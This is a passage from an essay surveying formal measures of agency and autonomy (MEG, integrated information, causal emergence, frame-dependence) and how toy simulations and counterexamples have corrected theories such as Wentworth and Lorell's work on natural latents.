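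The argument for treating autonomy as several properties is that many of the measures quantify different things. Albantakis sorts them into *self-determination* (how far a system determines its own states), *closure* (whether it forms a unit separate from its environment) and *agency* (whether its actions have internal causes). An agent can score high on one of these and low on another. One agent with fixed symbols had low causal A and zero Φ, but its hidden units were responsible for a large share of its actions. Another had an intermediate causal A, but its hidden units were responsible for only a small share. An agent with two changing symbols scored high on all three measures.

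The experiment doesn't test whether a system generated its own mechanisms or whether it can modify them from within, two distinctions that Albantakis cites from Margaret Boden. Each agent's wiring was fixed throughout its lifetime, so none of the 97 agents could have scored well on the second.

A lack of correlation doesn't show which reading is right, because a measure can fail to correlate with the rest whether it tracks a separate property or nothing useful. A case where people already know the answer helps. The clock and lamp are such a case for self-determination, and there the causal measure does better than A. The three agents give some support to the reading that the measures track separate properties, since "does it determine its own states?" and "do its actions have internal causes?" are both sensible questions with different answers.

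Recent work tends to distinguish separate properties of agency. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) defines self-determination and under-determination separately and tries out measures of them in Conway's Game of Life. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats empowerment as potential influence and compares it with measures of what a person can achieve. It notes that the action distribution used to calculate empowerment isn't a prediction of what the person will do.

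The disagreement over Φ is harder to settle. For Albantakis, two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy, because how a system produces its behaviour matters. Dennett's account implies the opposite for agency, which it bases only on how well attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts what the system does. An engineer can replace a network that contains loops with a larger one that has none and gives the same outputs for any fixed number of steps. Φ would fall to zero, which matters for whether the system is a single unified thing, but every prediction about its behaviour over those steps would stay the same.

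## How results change with the prior, the variables and the level of detail

Albantakis found that different measures can rank the same agents differently. A single measure can also reverse its ranking of two agents if the experimenter changes the variables, the prior or the level of detail.

### Two mice and two variables

Suppose again that the cheese is equally often on the left and the right. One mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes left. MEG compares how well a goal predicts a policy with how well random choice predicts it, and the experimenter decides what the goal may depend on.

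If goals may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the cheese-follower scores log 2 = 0.69 nats. The always-left mouse scores 0 because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. If goals may depend only on which side the mouse reaches, the always-left mouse scores 0.69. The cheese-follower then scores 0 because it reaches each side half the time, and the most random policy that does so is a coin flip.

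| Goals may depend on | Cheese-follower | Always-left mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| The side reached | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Allowing both side and cheese as variables doesn't determine which mouse is more goal-directed. A utility function of both can reward each combination separately, so every deterministic mouse is the only optimal one for some utility function. Adding a variable never lowers a score, because the old utility functions are still allowed.

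The first two rows measure different things, one the pursuit of cheese and the other the pursuit of a side, so the reversal isn't a defect. The only mistake would be to report that a mouse "scored 0.69" without saying which goal the score is for.

MEG's dependence on how finely the experimenter divides the actions is harder to defend, and MacDermott and colleagues list it among the measure's limitations. Suppose the experimenter records two ways of stepping left, with the left paw first or the right paw first, but only one way of stepping right. Random choice now gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3. If goals depend only on the side reached, a mouse that always goes left and uses both paws equally often scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, while a mouse that always goes right scores log 3 = 1.10. Both mice scored 0.69 with two actions, and their scores have changed only because the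 experimenter now records left steps in more detail.

This suggests a rough test. Dependence on a choice is a defect unless changing the choice also changes the question. *Discovering agents* fails the test because its result for the mouse depends on how the experimenter labels the variables.

### How far evidence can correct a prior

Suppose an agent model gives each observed step a probability of 0.9, and a random device gives it 0.25. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 3.6, which adds log₂ 3.6 = 1.85 bits of evidence. If the experimenter's prior penalises the goal by 20 bits, the evidence after ten steps is 18.5 bits, and the odds are about 2.9 to 1 against an agent. After eleven steps, the evidence is 20.3 bits and the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour. After twenty steps, the odds are more than 100,000 to 1 in favour.

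The prior therefore determines the verdict on a short run but has little effect on a long one. Mistakes by the agent delay the change of verdict. If the model divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three moves, a wrong move reduces the evidence for the model by 2.9 bits, and one such move delays the change from the eleventh step to the fourteenth.

More data don't help when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. If the device hypothesis uses the rule "step towards the cheese" and, like the agent hypothesis, gives each observed step a probability of 0.9, each step adds zero bits of evidence. The 20-bit penalty then keeps the odds against an agent at about a million to one, however many steps are observed. The same problem arises between goals, because a mouse that wants cheese and always makes the best move behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always makes the worst.

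The experimenter has to change the situation to separate such hypotheses. If a glass wall blocks the direct path to the cheese and the only way around it starts with a step backwards, the rule and the goal predict different steps, so observations provide evidence again.

Evidence for a goal can also fail to outweigh the penalty on long descriptions because the penalty grows with the data. If a goal is just a list of the system's moves, and each move is one of four possibilities, the list needs 2 bits per move. Predicting a move perfectly gains exactly 2 bits over the random device, which gives each move a probability of 0.25. The gain therefore never exceeds the penalty, however long the run, so the penalty can rule out a goal made to fit the data.

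No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero. An experimenter who leaves a variable out of the target variables gives a prior of zero to every goal that depends on it.

### Merging states

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it jumps to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it always stays in D. Its effective information (the mutual information between one state and the next when all starting states are equally likely) is 0.81 bits.

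If the experimenter merges A, B and C into one state, the new description has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit. Merging A with B and C with D instead gives 0.08 bits. The same system can therefore score 0.08, 0.81 or 1 bit, depending on which states, if any, are merged.

Published examples show similar changes. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a network of four on-off variables with an effective information of 1.15 bits. One way of merging its states raises this to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18 bits. In Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), merging the states of an eight-state system raises its effective information from 0.55 bits to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase *causal emergence*.

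A coarser description can contain more information than a finer one only if the distribution of starting states changes, because merging states under a fixed distribution only discards information. Starting the four-state system in every state equally often puts it in D a quarter of the time, while doing the same with the merged version puts it in D half the time. If the original system also starts in D half the time, its mutual information is 1 bit, the same as the merged version's. So the claim that the merged description has more causal power depends on whether its states should be weighted equally.

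*Consilience in Causation*, however, reports the same increase for more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, so it isn't peculiar to effective information. *Quantifying emergent complexity* adds that most possible ways of merging states, such as grouping a computer's logic gates at random, are poor descriptions of how a system works.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) gives two conditions for a usable merger. The merged states should predict their own future, and each should adequately represent the detailed states it replaces. Merging C with D fails the first condition because what happens next depends on which of them the system is in. Merging A, B and C meets both because the three states behave identically.

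### Changing the time step

Changing the time step can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one bit keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise flips. A second bit always repeats its value from two steps earlier, and coin flips set its first two values. On the autonomy measure A*, the first bit scores higher one step ahead (0.53 bits against 0), but the second scores higher two steps ahead (1 bit against 0.32).

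Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, tested whether integrated information, Φ, identifies the right time step. They simulated two channels that influence each other after a delay of 10 steps, and measured Φ at different step lengths. For each length, they either compared the state at one moment with the state that many steps later or averaged the signal over blocks of that length. Φ was highest at 10 steps with both methods.

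Leung and Tsuchiya then applied both methods to electrical recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies. As the time step grew, Φ tended to fall with the first method and rise with the second. Neither method gave a peak at an intermediate time step. However, the ratio of Φ in awake flies to Φ in anaesthetised flies did peak at about 5 milliseconds with the first method, but not with the second. This disagreement between methods is harder to resolve than in the simulation, where they could check the answer against a delay they had chosen, because nobody knows the corresponding delay for the fly.

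### One agent or many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, asked when a group counts as an agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, whose votes set each country's level of pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. As a baseline, they predicted no change.

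| Voting method | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens are rational agents in all three cases, but treating the countries as agents is useful only with the first two voting methods. The third may fail partly because it is difficult to train a neural network to translate the citizens' preferences into a country's when chance decides the outcome.

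Moving to a coarser level can also change the goal. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, a single reward-maximising agent is a valid summary of the pair.

They also prove a limit on this. If the parts follow fixed policies that never respond to changes in how the rest of the system works, and one further condition holds, the parts can't form a larger agent that does respond.

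### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a *reference frame*. They start from an account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that each requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. The boundary of a learning program could contain its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and its optimal policy can differ between the two.
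- It is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source depends on which variables the model contains.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of 20 degrees, so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts its behaviour. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs. That is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

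"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that agency depends on the frame because it requires four properties that each depend on the frame. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a mathematical definition of frames and a proof for later work. It also leaves open how to choose a frame, but suggests that Dennett's criterion of predictive usefulness could become a rule for doing so.

The examples are convincing evidence that choices are needed, but less convincing evidence for Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. Someone who wants to know whether a mouse is after cheese has a clear reason to prefer the first row of the table above. Some systems may also get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. For example, the coin-flipping mouse scores zero on MEG whatever variables the goal may depend on.

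Velocity is also relative to a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting it between frames, and quantities that are the same in every frame. Theories of agency have only a few partial equivalents. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change MEG, for example, and adding a target variable never lowers it. But no general rule converts a score for cheese into a score for the side reached, and the two mice show that one score can be zero while the other is at its maximum.

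### Harmless, incomplete or resolvable

One response is to accept that agency is relative to an observer. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, links goals to a part of the world whose entropy falls, as when a football that could be anywhere in a stadium ends up in the goal. Picking out that part is a creative task for the observer, and Samengo concludes that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard say that several accounts of a system's intentions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

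This response fits the two mice well. It is less helpful with an unfamiliar system, where nobody knows which variables to try.

Others think this dependence shows that the definition is missing something. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to the intentional stance partly because whether it counts a system as an agent may depend on the observer's assumptions. It looks instead for laws at a coarser level by which a system determines its own actions and goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise treats Markov blankets and similar formalisms as redescriptions of agency that already exists in the system's own organisation.

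This seems right for the example of the mouse's paws, where a better definition should remove the dependence on notation. But "does it pursue cheese?" and "does it pursue the left side?" would remain different questions whatever is added to MEG. Someone who defines agency by a system's organisation must also decide which disruptions end that organisation, as with the block in the Game of Life that loses a cell and regains it.

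A third group hopes to find a privileged description. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) selects the level of detail at which integrated information is highest. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to systems built from units of different sizes and speeds. A large unit must be more integrated than the alternatives within it, and must have exactly two states so that finer mechanisms can't be hidden inside it. In the paper's examples, systems with large units can have more integrated information than the corresponding systems of small ones.

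The rule is very hard to apply. There are 65,536 ways to assign the 16 joint states of four on-off parts to the two states of a larger unit. If the unit's state depends on two successive moments, there are about 10⁷⁷ ways. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, consider searching them all infeasible for any real physical system. They also argue that an earlier version of Φ has no definite value for many systems, even in principle. That version required a distance between states that the theory didn't fix, a bounded set of states, and a future that depends only on the present. If the last requirement fails at even one level of detail, the maximum is undefined. Marshall and colleagues' framework still assumes two-state units whose future depends only on the present.

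Choosing the description with the highest score also wouldn't work for every measure. With MEG, it would favour the longest list of variables, which gives all deterministic mice the same top score. Φ avoids this problem because adding detail can lower Φ, but a system may be most integrated at one level of detail while its goals are easiest to predict at another.

### Checks an experimenter could report

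Even without agreement on how to choose a description, an experimenter can show how much a result depends on the choice. Several researchers have published checks of this kind:

- Trying more than one class of goals. MacDermott and colleagues did so in CliffWorld.
- Trying every level of detail. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, calculated Φ for simple systems under all possible groupings of parts and time steps. Where that is impossible, an experimenter can vary one choice at a time, as Leung and Tsuchiya did with the time step.
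- Trying several measures. Albantakis did so with the 97 evolved agents, and *Consilience in Causation* does so for causal emergence.
- Including cases without agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a system with only one available action, which may look active but controls nothing. The paper also warns against mistaking a schedule imposed from outside for the system's own choices.

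A study that compares agents with devices can also report how large a penalty on goals would reverse each verdict. Orseau and colleagues gave agents and devices equal priors, but readers can calculate these penalties from the published values. A penalty of about 10 bits would reclassify the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as a device, and about 17 bits would do the same for the one that detoured to the blue balloon. The triangle that changed its target would remain an agent up to about 49 bits. With a 20-bit penalty, its path would be the only one of the six still attributed to an agent.

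## Whether such experiments correct theories or only illustrate them

An experimenter can report every choice and still learn little if the experiment would have come out the same whether or not the theory was right. Of the twelve tests compared in the table, six targeted a definition and six targeted a theorem or a demonstration, which is a simulation presented as proof that something can happen.

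| Case | Target | Tester | Could it fail? | Result | What the theorists changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repairing cell (1974) | Demonstration | McMullin | Yes | Self-repair depended on an unpublished rule | McMullin and Varela published the rule |
| Simulated soup (2013) | Demonstration | Friston | In part, since the method always finds a blanket | A blanket around eight particles | Nothing |
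| Blankets in linear systems | Theorem | Biehl and colleagues | Yes | Counterexamples | Friston and colleagues narrowed the theory |
| Resampling natural latents | Theorem | Gillen and Harwood | Yes | A counterexample | Wentworth and Lorell gave up the bound and the proof that relied on it |
| Stochastic latents imply deterministic ones | Conjectured theorem | Harwood and Gillen | Yes | No counterexample | Nothing (Lorell later proved it) |
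| Chainability, general version | Conjectured theorem | Lorell | Yes | Counterexamples | Wentworth and Lorell kept a narrower version |
| MEG in CliffWorld | Definition | MacDermott and colleagues | Barely | Scores mostly as expected | Nothing |
| Agents and devices | Definition | Orseau and colleagues | Yes | A wrong verdict on one path of six | They let the model agents change goals |
| Counting the goals that fit a policy | Definition | Xu and Rivera | Yes | Classifiers overlooked damage to taxi policies | Nothing in the definition |
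| Optimizing systems in Life | Definition | Krakovna and Kumar, and a reader | Yes | Two faulty examples | They narrowed one example and removed the other |
| A glider's responses | Definition | Beer | In part | Most environments destroy a glider | Nothing |
| Autonomy of 97 evolved agents | Several definitions | Albantakis | Yes | The measures disagreed | Nothing |

### Who found the mistakes

The theorists changed something in six of the twelve cases, and outsiders prompted only slightly more of these changes than the theorists themselves did. Outsiders prompted three (the cell, the blankets and resampling), and the theorists prompted two (chainability and the model agents' goals). In the sixth, the Game of Life case, a reader caught the mistake about eaters and the theorists caught the one about the empty grid.

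The outsiders' corrections were more important, though. All three changed central claims that the authors had published as proved or demonstrated. The mistake in the 1974 cell went uncorrected for 23 years, the one about blankets for seven, and the one about resampling for about two months. The authors' own corrections changed a conjecture that was a few days old and one part of a model, which Orseau and colleagues replaced within the same paper.

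Authors usually don't record the mistakes they fix before publication, so the public record probably exaggerates the share of corrections that come from outsiders. Authors also sometimes had the evidence themselves. Wentworth and Lorell had counterexamples to resampling before Gillen and Harwood did, but dismissed them as rounding errors.

Experiments may also correct theorems and demonstrations more often than definitions. They did so in four of the six cases involving theorems or demonstrations and two of the six involving definitions. This is weak evidence, because if the six corrections had been spread over the twelve cases at random, four or more would have fallen on theorems and demonstrations 28% of the time. Three of the theorem cases also come from a single project.

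Orseau and colleagues replaced part of their agent model, and Krakovna and Kumar replaced examples but kept their formal definition. Nobody in the table gave up a definition because of a computation. The definition that fared worst counts a system as goal-directed if it maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches also meets this definition, and nobody needed a computer to show that.

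Definitions survive partly because their authors can restrict where they apply. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), a critique of Wentworth's research, gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Each particle's position carries information about the other's, and under Wentworth's definitions such shared information is an abstraction. But the shared information can disappear if a physicist instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours some variables and rules out those that mix distant places. One of the critics answered that a centre of mass mixes distant places and is still a perfectly reasonable variable, but the definitions did not change.

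### Severe tests

A sceptic can object that the theorist writes the definition, then picks an environment already knowing what the answer ought to be, and can adjust either one until the experiment gives that answer. Friston decided that the inside of the blanket would have eight particles. Orseau and colleagues changed their agent model after it gave the wrong result on a path, then reported the right result on the same path.

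Revising a theory after a failure is normal, and Orseau and colleagues had independent evidence that people switch goals. But the path that prompted the revision can't also be good evidence for it. It would have been better to test the revised model on new paths, chosen by someone who hadn't seen it.

The sceptic thinks these experiments lack what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a *severe test*, meaning one that a claim would probably have failed if it were false. Suppose someone thinks a theorem is as likely to be true as false, and a search for counterexamples finds none. This raises the probability that the theorem is true to 95% if the search would have caught a false theorem 95% of the time, but only to 53% if it would have caught one 10% of the time.

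In their CliffWorld experiments, MacDermott and colleagues found that MEG falls as an agent's moves become more random. This result can't settle whether MEG has anything to do with goals or only measures how predictable a policy is, because predictability also falls.

Their other experiment is a more severe test. The agent always played optimally, so it stayed predictable while its goal got easier to reach, yet MEG for the environment reward roughly halved, which counts against the critic. But when MacDermott and colleagues had the program search for the goal, the scores stayed high, much as a measure of predictability would have. For an unknown goal, then, neither experiment rules out the critic's explanation. The always-left mouse is better evidence against that explanation, as long as the target variable is the cheese, because the mouse is perfectly predictable and scores zero.

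Experimenters can also check how severe a test a numerical search provides by running it on a claim they know is false. The reader who used a language model to test Lorell's repaired theorem did this by checking that the same approach found counterexamples to the old theorem. Harwood and Gillen's search over three-valued variables failed a similar check, because it missed cases as bad as those they already knew from two-valued variables. The search was still useful for finding examples, but its failure to find worse cases was only weak evidence that none exist.

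### Opaque thought experiments

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) argue that a simulation can tell theorists something new even though a program can only work out what follows from its rules. Their paper, *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, is about evolutionary simulations in artificial life. It starts from two seemingly opposed views, that a simulation is a kind of thought experiment and that it is a realistic imitation of nature, and arrives at a version of the first. In an *opaque thought experiment*, the conclusion follows from the premises but not in an obvious way, so people have to investigate the simulation to find out why it behaves as it does.

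The tiny-mixtures example is an ordinary thought experiment, because anyone can follow it by hand from premises to conclusion. The first counterexample to the resampling theorem, by contrast, was a computer-generated list of probabilities that broke the bound, and nobody could see why. Gillen and Harwood tried to reduce it to a simple expression and failed. Wentworth and Lorell then set out to simplify it until it made intuitive sense, hoping to build new theory around whatever was going wrong.

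On this account, a simulation can correct a theory because theorists don't know everything their assumptions imply. A simulation merely illustrates a theory if its author could have predicted its result. Most of the CliffWorld results are illustrations in this sense, but Beer's count of the environments a glider survives is not one.

The output of such experiments is rarely self-explanatory. When a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* asked how Wentworth and Lorell had found the key to their proof, the reply was that they had found it through algebra. Their numerical experiments had sometimes produced latents with the right structure, but they "didn't notice that until we knew to look for it".

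One result of Harwood and Gillen's work on pairs of fair bits has a clear explanation. Graphs in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* show that stochastic latents lose their whole advantage over deterministic ones once the bits disagree more than about a quarter of the time. From that point on, the best latent of either kind is the constant one, which carries no information. Harwood and Gillen used a symbolic program to show that no small change to the constant latent improves it in that range, but they had no compact proof.

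A short calculation explains the threshold. Let J be the information that a latent carries about the two bits together, and let I₁ and I₂ be the information it carries about each. Its three errors add up to

I(X₁; X₂) + 3J − 2I₁ − 2I₂

For the constant latent, only the first term remains. For a latent with very little information, I₁ + I₂ is at most about (1 + ρ)J, where ρ is the correlation between the bits. Such a latent therefore adds at least (1 − 2ρ)J to the constant latent's error, which is positive if ρ is below ½. For fair bits, ρ is below ½ exactly when they disagree more than a quarter of the time. The calculation covers only latents close to the constant one, so the evidence that no very different latent does better is still numerical.

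Philosophers also use "opaque" in a stronger sense. According to Beisbart (2021), Paul Humphreys calls a simulation opaque, roughly speaking, if nobody can know all the computational steps between its inputs and outputs. Few of the systems here are opaque in that sense, since small systems are chosen partly because people can inspect them. The first Lean proof about natural latents comes closer to being opaque. A computer checked every step, but Lorell couldn't say what the constant of 1771 had to do with the problem.

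If simulations are like thought experiments, they are also limited in what they can be evidence for. In *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, Silverman and Bullock (2004) discuss the worry that artificial life can't supply new data about life until people agree on what life is. They compare artificial life with accepted scientific tools that also depend heavily on theory. Tests of definitions of agency have a similar problem, because the experimenter needs an opinion about which systems are agents to judge whether a measure has sorted them correctly, and the computation can't provide one.

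### What writing the program adds

The best argument for these experiments is that programmers can't leave terms vague. Anyone who ran the published algorithm for the 1974 cell, for example, would eventually see the substrate run out, which a reader of the prose could easily miss. Krakovna and Kumar argued entirely in words, and a reader had to correct their claim about eaters.

Chan and colleagues explain that a critic has to refute each possible meaning of an ambiguous claim, while a single counterexample refutes a formal one. The claim's author can then look for a repair. Wentworth and Lorell's chainability conjecture went through this cycle within days.

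A small example can also correct a theory without a program. In March 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had worked on similar questions, published a critical review of Wentworth's research. He disputed the claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets will pass up certain gains. Soares pressed for specifics until they were discussing two people, Alice and Bob. Someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. Then someone offers a deal in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Together the deals would have made each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that two capable people would take both deals, or agree beforehand to share the proceeds. According to Soares, he had tried several times to convey the objection in abstract terms without success, but Wentworth seemed to accept the concrete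 version immediately.

Quick tests also save people from trying to prove false claims. A commenter on the August 2025 proof disliked one complicated part and tried to replace it with various simple transformations. None worked, and the commenter concluded that people should test ideas before trying to prove them.

### Critics of the work on natural latents

Chan and colleagues complained, among other things, that there had been too few experiments. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds learn similar concepts. Wentworth had called it mainly an empirical claim, and in April, September and December 2021 had sounded optimistic about testing it soon. By March 2023 there had been no major test, and Chan and colleagues thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making more progress on the question.

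They also doubted that other people would fill the gap. Wentworth had left some mathematical details for any interested mathematician to tidy up, but nobody had done so. Two of the main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before Chan and colleagues wrote the first complete proofs. Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that a short summary captures everything about a system that matters far away, although the theorems didn't address how short the summary would be.

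Wentworth conceded the last point and admitted to having been overexcited. Wentworth replied that there had been some experiments in summer 2022, which were simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They were meant to find the right answers quickly, not to persuade anyone. Wentworth added that for the details still in doubt, it was hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. Wentworth defended informal proofs in a similar way, arguing that academics have an incentive to make their work easy to defend, which leads them to formalise ideas before they have found the right form for them. One of the critics agreed about the incentive but thought that more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster.

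Soares had a more basic complaint about one of the theorems. The theorem was meant to explain concepts such as "window" by the fact that other windows carry information about the features of a window one hasn't seen. But it applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are finitely many windows. Soares also constructed an infinite case whose mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite versions. Nobody could have tested this theorem on a small system, and Soares found it hard even to understand without finite examples.

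The events of 2025 mostly support the critics on precision. Two outsiders could refute one of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems with a short program because the pair were by then stating theorems for finite systems with explicit approximation errors. The episode also fits Soares's overall verdict that Wentworth had good intuitions but put too much weight on weak technical results. Wentworth and Lorell had planned to base nearly all their next work on a proof that turned out to be invalid, although the claim they were trying to prove was true.

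The complaint about missing experiments still applies to the hypothesis itself. The numerical work on natural latents tested whether certain theorems hold, and its results would have been the same even if different minds shared no concepts.

### Whether toy results carry over to large neural networks

Another objection is that we can learn nothing about neural networks with billions of parameters from results about mice, gliders and pairs of bits. How much this matters depends on the claim.

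An example's small size doesn't matter when it is a counterexample to a theorem about every probability distribution, because the theorem covers small distributions too. A theorist can restrict the theorem to realistic distributions, but then has to say which ones those are. Likewise, a definition of agency in general has to give a sensible answer for a mouse in a row of three squares, though a measure meant only for language models doesn't.

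Success in a small system, such as a forty-square grid, is little evidence that anyone can compute the measure for a language model, or that it would produce sensible results there. Even in CliffWorld, the search for an unknown goal once missed the best one. Xu and Rivera's classifiers didn't even carry over from one group of taxi policies to damaged versions of another.

The natural abstraction hypothesis needs evidence from systems that learn. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems establish what follows if an agent's latents are natural, but not whether any network has such latents. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence from machine learning as mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but separate training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently. In a 2023 experiment that Chan worked on, networks learning the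 same algebraic task acquired different representations in different orders, even with the same design and data order. Experiments like this can provide evidence about the hypothesis even when the networks are small, because the networks learn their latents in training and the researchers don't choose them.

Small systems also make it hard to see how much computation a task requires. Some functions that scramble a message are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The message and its scrambled version contain the same information, so a theory based on mutual information treats them as equivalent, even though the scrambled version is useless on its own. Chan and colleagues point out that two minds could share a concept in this useless sense. With three-bit messages the problem never shows up, because anyone can undo the scrambling by listing all eight cases. Wentworth agreed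 that the theory had to deal with how minds encode their concepts, and was by then working mainly on that.
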